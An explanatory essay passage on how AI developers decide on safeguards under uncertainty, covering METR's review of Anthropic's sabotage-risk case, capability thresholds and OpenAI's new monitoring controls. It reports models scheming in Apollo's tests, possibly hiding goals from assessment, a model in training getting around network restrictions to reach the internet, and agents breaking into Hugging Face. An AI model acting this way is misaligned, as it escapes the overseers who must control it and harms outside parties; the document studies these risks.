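| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring and security | Agree |

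The second claim is that the assessment's result was clean, and the third is about how sensitive the assessment was. METR accepts that the result was clean but is unsure how much it shows, because it is concerned about evaluation awareness and knew of mildly misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. It also thinks the evidence for the third claim, taken together, is not strong.

This doubt weakens other parts of the case. Anthropic considered eight ways sabotage could lead to catastrophe, and METR thinks the arguments about three of them are weaker because they rely on the alignment assessment. Those three are widespread underperformance on safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and sabotaging decisions within major governments.

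METR's other major objection is that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do unaided. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had first said this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR suspects the follow-up may have pressured them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

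METR still agrees with the main claim, and is more confident in it because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence for keeping a model on the market, but no developer has it when first deciding whether to release one.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing the first draft of METR's review, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR still recommends, among other things, that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of internal sessions with its coding product, up from 10%, and keep some alignment tests separate from any retraining so that they remain a fair check.

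### Acting when nobody can rule a capability out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. It had designed them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in every earlier model. It had not established that Opus 4 had the ability, but could no longer rule it out. Anthropic added filters that check for such help in real time and strengthened protection of the model's weights against theft.

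OpenAI makes similar decisions using two capability levels, defined in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model with *High* capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with *Critical* capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer by itself, as High capability in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it added monitoring and refusal training. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity. Again it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it couldn't rule it out. It expanded its monitoring and offered the advanced cyber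 capabilities through a programme for trusted users.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary internal tests, it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it met stricter security controls.

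OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new controls, some of which were also a response to the Hugging Face break-in. The controls isolate code written by the model and cut high-risk work off from the internet. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule applies the logic of the decision threshold, because staff have to act on unresolved doubt without waiting for proof of a problem.

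On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and limited access to its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. If OpenAI had waited for this rating before tightening its controls, work on Astra would have continued under weaker ones for another 25 days.

Precaution turned out to be justified for Astra, but most decisions to take precautions are hard to check afterwards. If nobody makes a weapon with Opus 4, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been able to help.

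"Cannot rule out" is also too weak a test by itself, since nobody can completely rule out any capability. In Anthropic's case the phrase had a practical meaning, because the company had been able to rule out the same capability in earlier models. A developer could make the test more precise by stating how likely the capability must be before the developer would act. That threshold should be very low for weapons that could kill many thousands of people, because the preventable loss is so large.

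### Safety margins

The European Union's code of practice requires developers to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. According to Apollo Research, these margins must account for possible changes and for the limitations and uncertainties of the assessment.

A margin means acting before the estimate reaches an unacceptable level. Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous to release openly if it can solve 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and better prompts or tools have raised similar models' scores by up to 15 points after release. The developer should then restrict any new model that scores above 35%.

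The developer could instead apply the margin to the probability. In the running example, it might halve the threshold from 8% to 4%. Two independent clean scans, which leave a probability of 4.7%, would no longer be enough to go without safeguards. A third would lower it to 2.1%.

A margin of this kind can count the same doubt twice. The 10% estimate already includes the chance that the scan missed the capability, so that chance is not a reason to lower the threshold. A margin is for doubts that the calculation leaves out, such as the 60% sensitivity being a guess. An assessor who has already averaged over several possible sensitivities needs less margin. The choice between 8% and 4% is still a judgment, and the developer should publish the reasons for it.

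### When people dispute the numbers

The threshold depends on the estimated loss, and estimates may differ by a factor of ten or more. If the safeguards prevent a loss of 500 instead of 50, the threshold falls to 0.8%, and an assessor who starts at 20% would need five independent clean scans to get below it. If they prevent a loss of only 20, the threshold is 20%, and one clean scan is more than enough.

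Priors are just as open to dispute. Suppose informed people start anywhere between 5% and 25%. After one clean scan, their probabilities range from 2.3% to 12.9%, which includes the 8% threshold. Different rules for dealing with such a range lead to different decisions:

| What the rule compares | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at the assessor's own estimate, 10% | 5.0 | 4.0 | Add them |
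| Expected cost at the average of the two extremes, 7.6% | 3.8 | 4.0 | Go without |
| Highest expected cost in the range | 6.5 | 4.0 | Add them |
| Greatest regret in the range | 2.5 | 2.9 | Go without |
| Worst outcome, however unlikely | 50 | 4 | Add them |

*Regret* here is the expected cost of a choice minus that of the better choice. At 12.9%, going without safeguards has an expected cost of 6.5, which is 2.5 more than the cost of adding them. At 2.3%, adding them costs 4, which is 2.9 more than the expected loss of 1.1 without them. A developer who wants to minimize the greatest possible regret would therefore go without safeguards.

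The first four rules give different recommendations only because the range of probabilities includes the 8% threshold. All four would recommend safeguards if everyone's probability were above 8%, and none would if everyone's were below it. An assessor can report the range and say whether it includes the threshold. If it does, running another scan is a better use of time than arguing about rules, provided the scan is sensitive enough to move people's probabilities across the threshold.

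The last rule is different because it ignores probability altogether. It would recommend paying 4 for safeguards against a one-in-a-million chance of losing 50.

### What precaution costs

A developer could apply that rule to any model, since an assessor can always imagine a capability that testing missed. The rule can also favor releasing a model. A model that is good at attacking software is usually also good at finding flaws for people to fix, so the worst outcome of withholding it might be an attack that it would have helped to prevent. When both options have a terrible worst case, the rule doesn't help a developer choose between them without probabilities.

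OpenAI's framework limits precaution to harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These criteria exclude many speculative worries, but they may also exclude real dangers that nobody can yet measure, which is a serious gap for systems that are hard to inspect.

Caution can increase computing needs and delay research. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also reports great cost and delays to its research, and a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold on 18 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work in the move to the more secure systems, which suggests that the restrictions had delayed safety research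 too.

Assessors can also be too cautious. Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. Its *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares that version with the one Anthropic released. The released model schemed about half as often in tests that gave it no goal or encouragement, but its rate of scheming did not change significantly in tests that strongly pushed it towards a goal. Apollo remained unsure whether its advice had been right or overly cautious, and planned to make more targeted recommendations in future. A recommendation to fix a particular behaviour before release would have been easier to act on and to check.

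### Developers as judges of their own evidence

A developer pays for safeguards itself, but much of the harm they prevent would fall on other people. Suppose the developer in the running example would bear only a quarter of the loss of 50, through lawsuits and lost customers. Its own loss would then be 12.5, and its threshold would be 32%. It could accept the assessor's 10% estimate and still have a financial reason to release the model without safeguards.

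The developer also usually makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* adds that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that the overall risk doesn't increase. OpenAI itself would judge whether the risk had increased.

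Outside review helps, but the developer can control that too. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto and required only one change, to the wording of a minor point. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

*The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including Astra's, resigned in October 2026. He believes AI companies are not nearly careful enough, and that the problem lies in their culture as well as the rules. This is one person's judgment, but he was well placed to see how OpenAI turned test results into published conclusions.

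OpenAI has since proposed requiring all developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, explains that the limits would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Common limits would put careful developers at less of a competitive disadvantage. But OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

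### Steps that a developer can undo

The developer can often start with one option and change to another when new evidence arrives, rather than make a single choice. This is possible when the model runs on the developer's own computers, but not after the developer has published the weights, because anyone who downloaded them can keep using them.

To see what this flexibility is worth, suppose people will use the model in the running example for ten months, with the loss of 50 and the safeguards' cost of 4 spread evenly over that time. Also suppose that a second scan with 60% sensitivity takes one month.

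| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 5.0 |
| Keep safeguards on for all ten months | 4.0 |
| Start without safeguards, and add them if the scan is positive | 2.8 |
| Start with safeguards, and remove them if the scan is clean | 2.7 |

The two flexible plans are much better than the fixed ones and almost equal to each other. But if someone could cause the whole loss as soon as the model was available without safeguards, a positive scan would come too late. Starting without safeguards would then have an expected loss of 5, compared with 2.9 for starting with them. A developer who suspects this kind of danger should therefore start with the safeguards and relax them later.

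OpenAI now has a similar sequence. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, from research in sealed-off environments to use by employees and then release to customers, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's standards. The company gave up a product launch but can still release the model later.

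Pausing is another reversible step. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got around the company's network restrictions on 20 September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

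Such a control limits the damage only if somebody notices the problem in time, and it can't undo what a model has already done. Using a model only inside the company isn't fully reversible either. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The developer of a model with strong hacking skills may therefore need to decide on safeguards before the first test that gives the model network access.

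A limited release is most useful if the developer states in advance which results would lead it to add safeguards or withdraw the model. Otherwise, once it has paying customers, it may find reasons to dismiss a warning that it would have taken seriously before the launch. The developer could, for example, offer the model to 200 vetted customers for three months, monitor every session and rerun the capability tests whenever someone publishes better tools.
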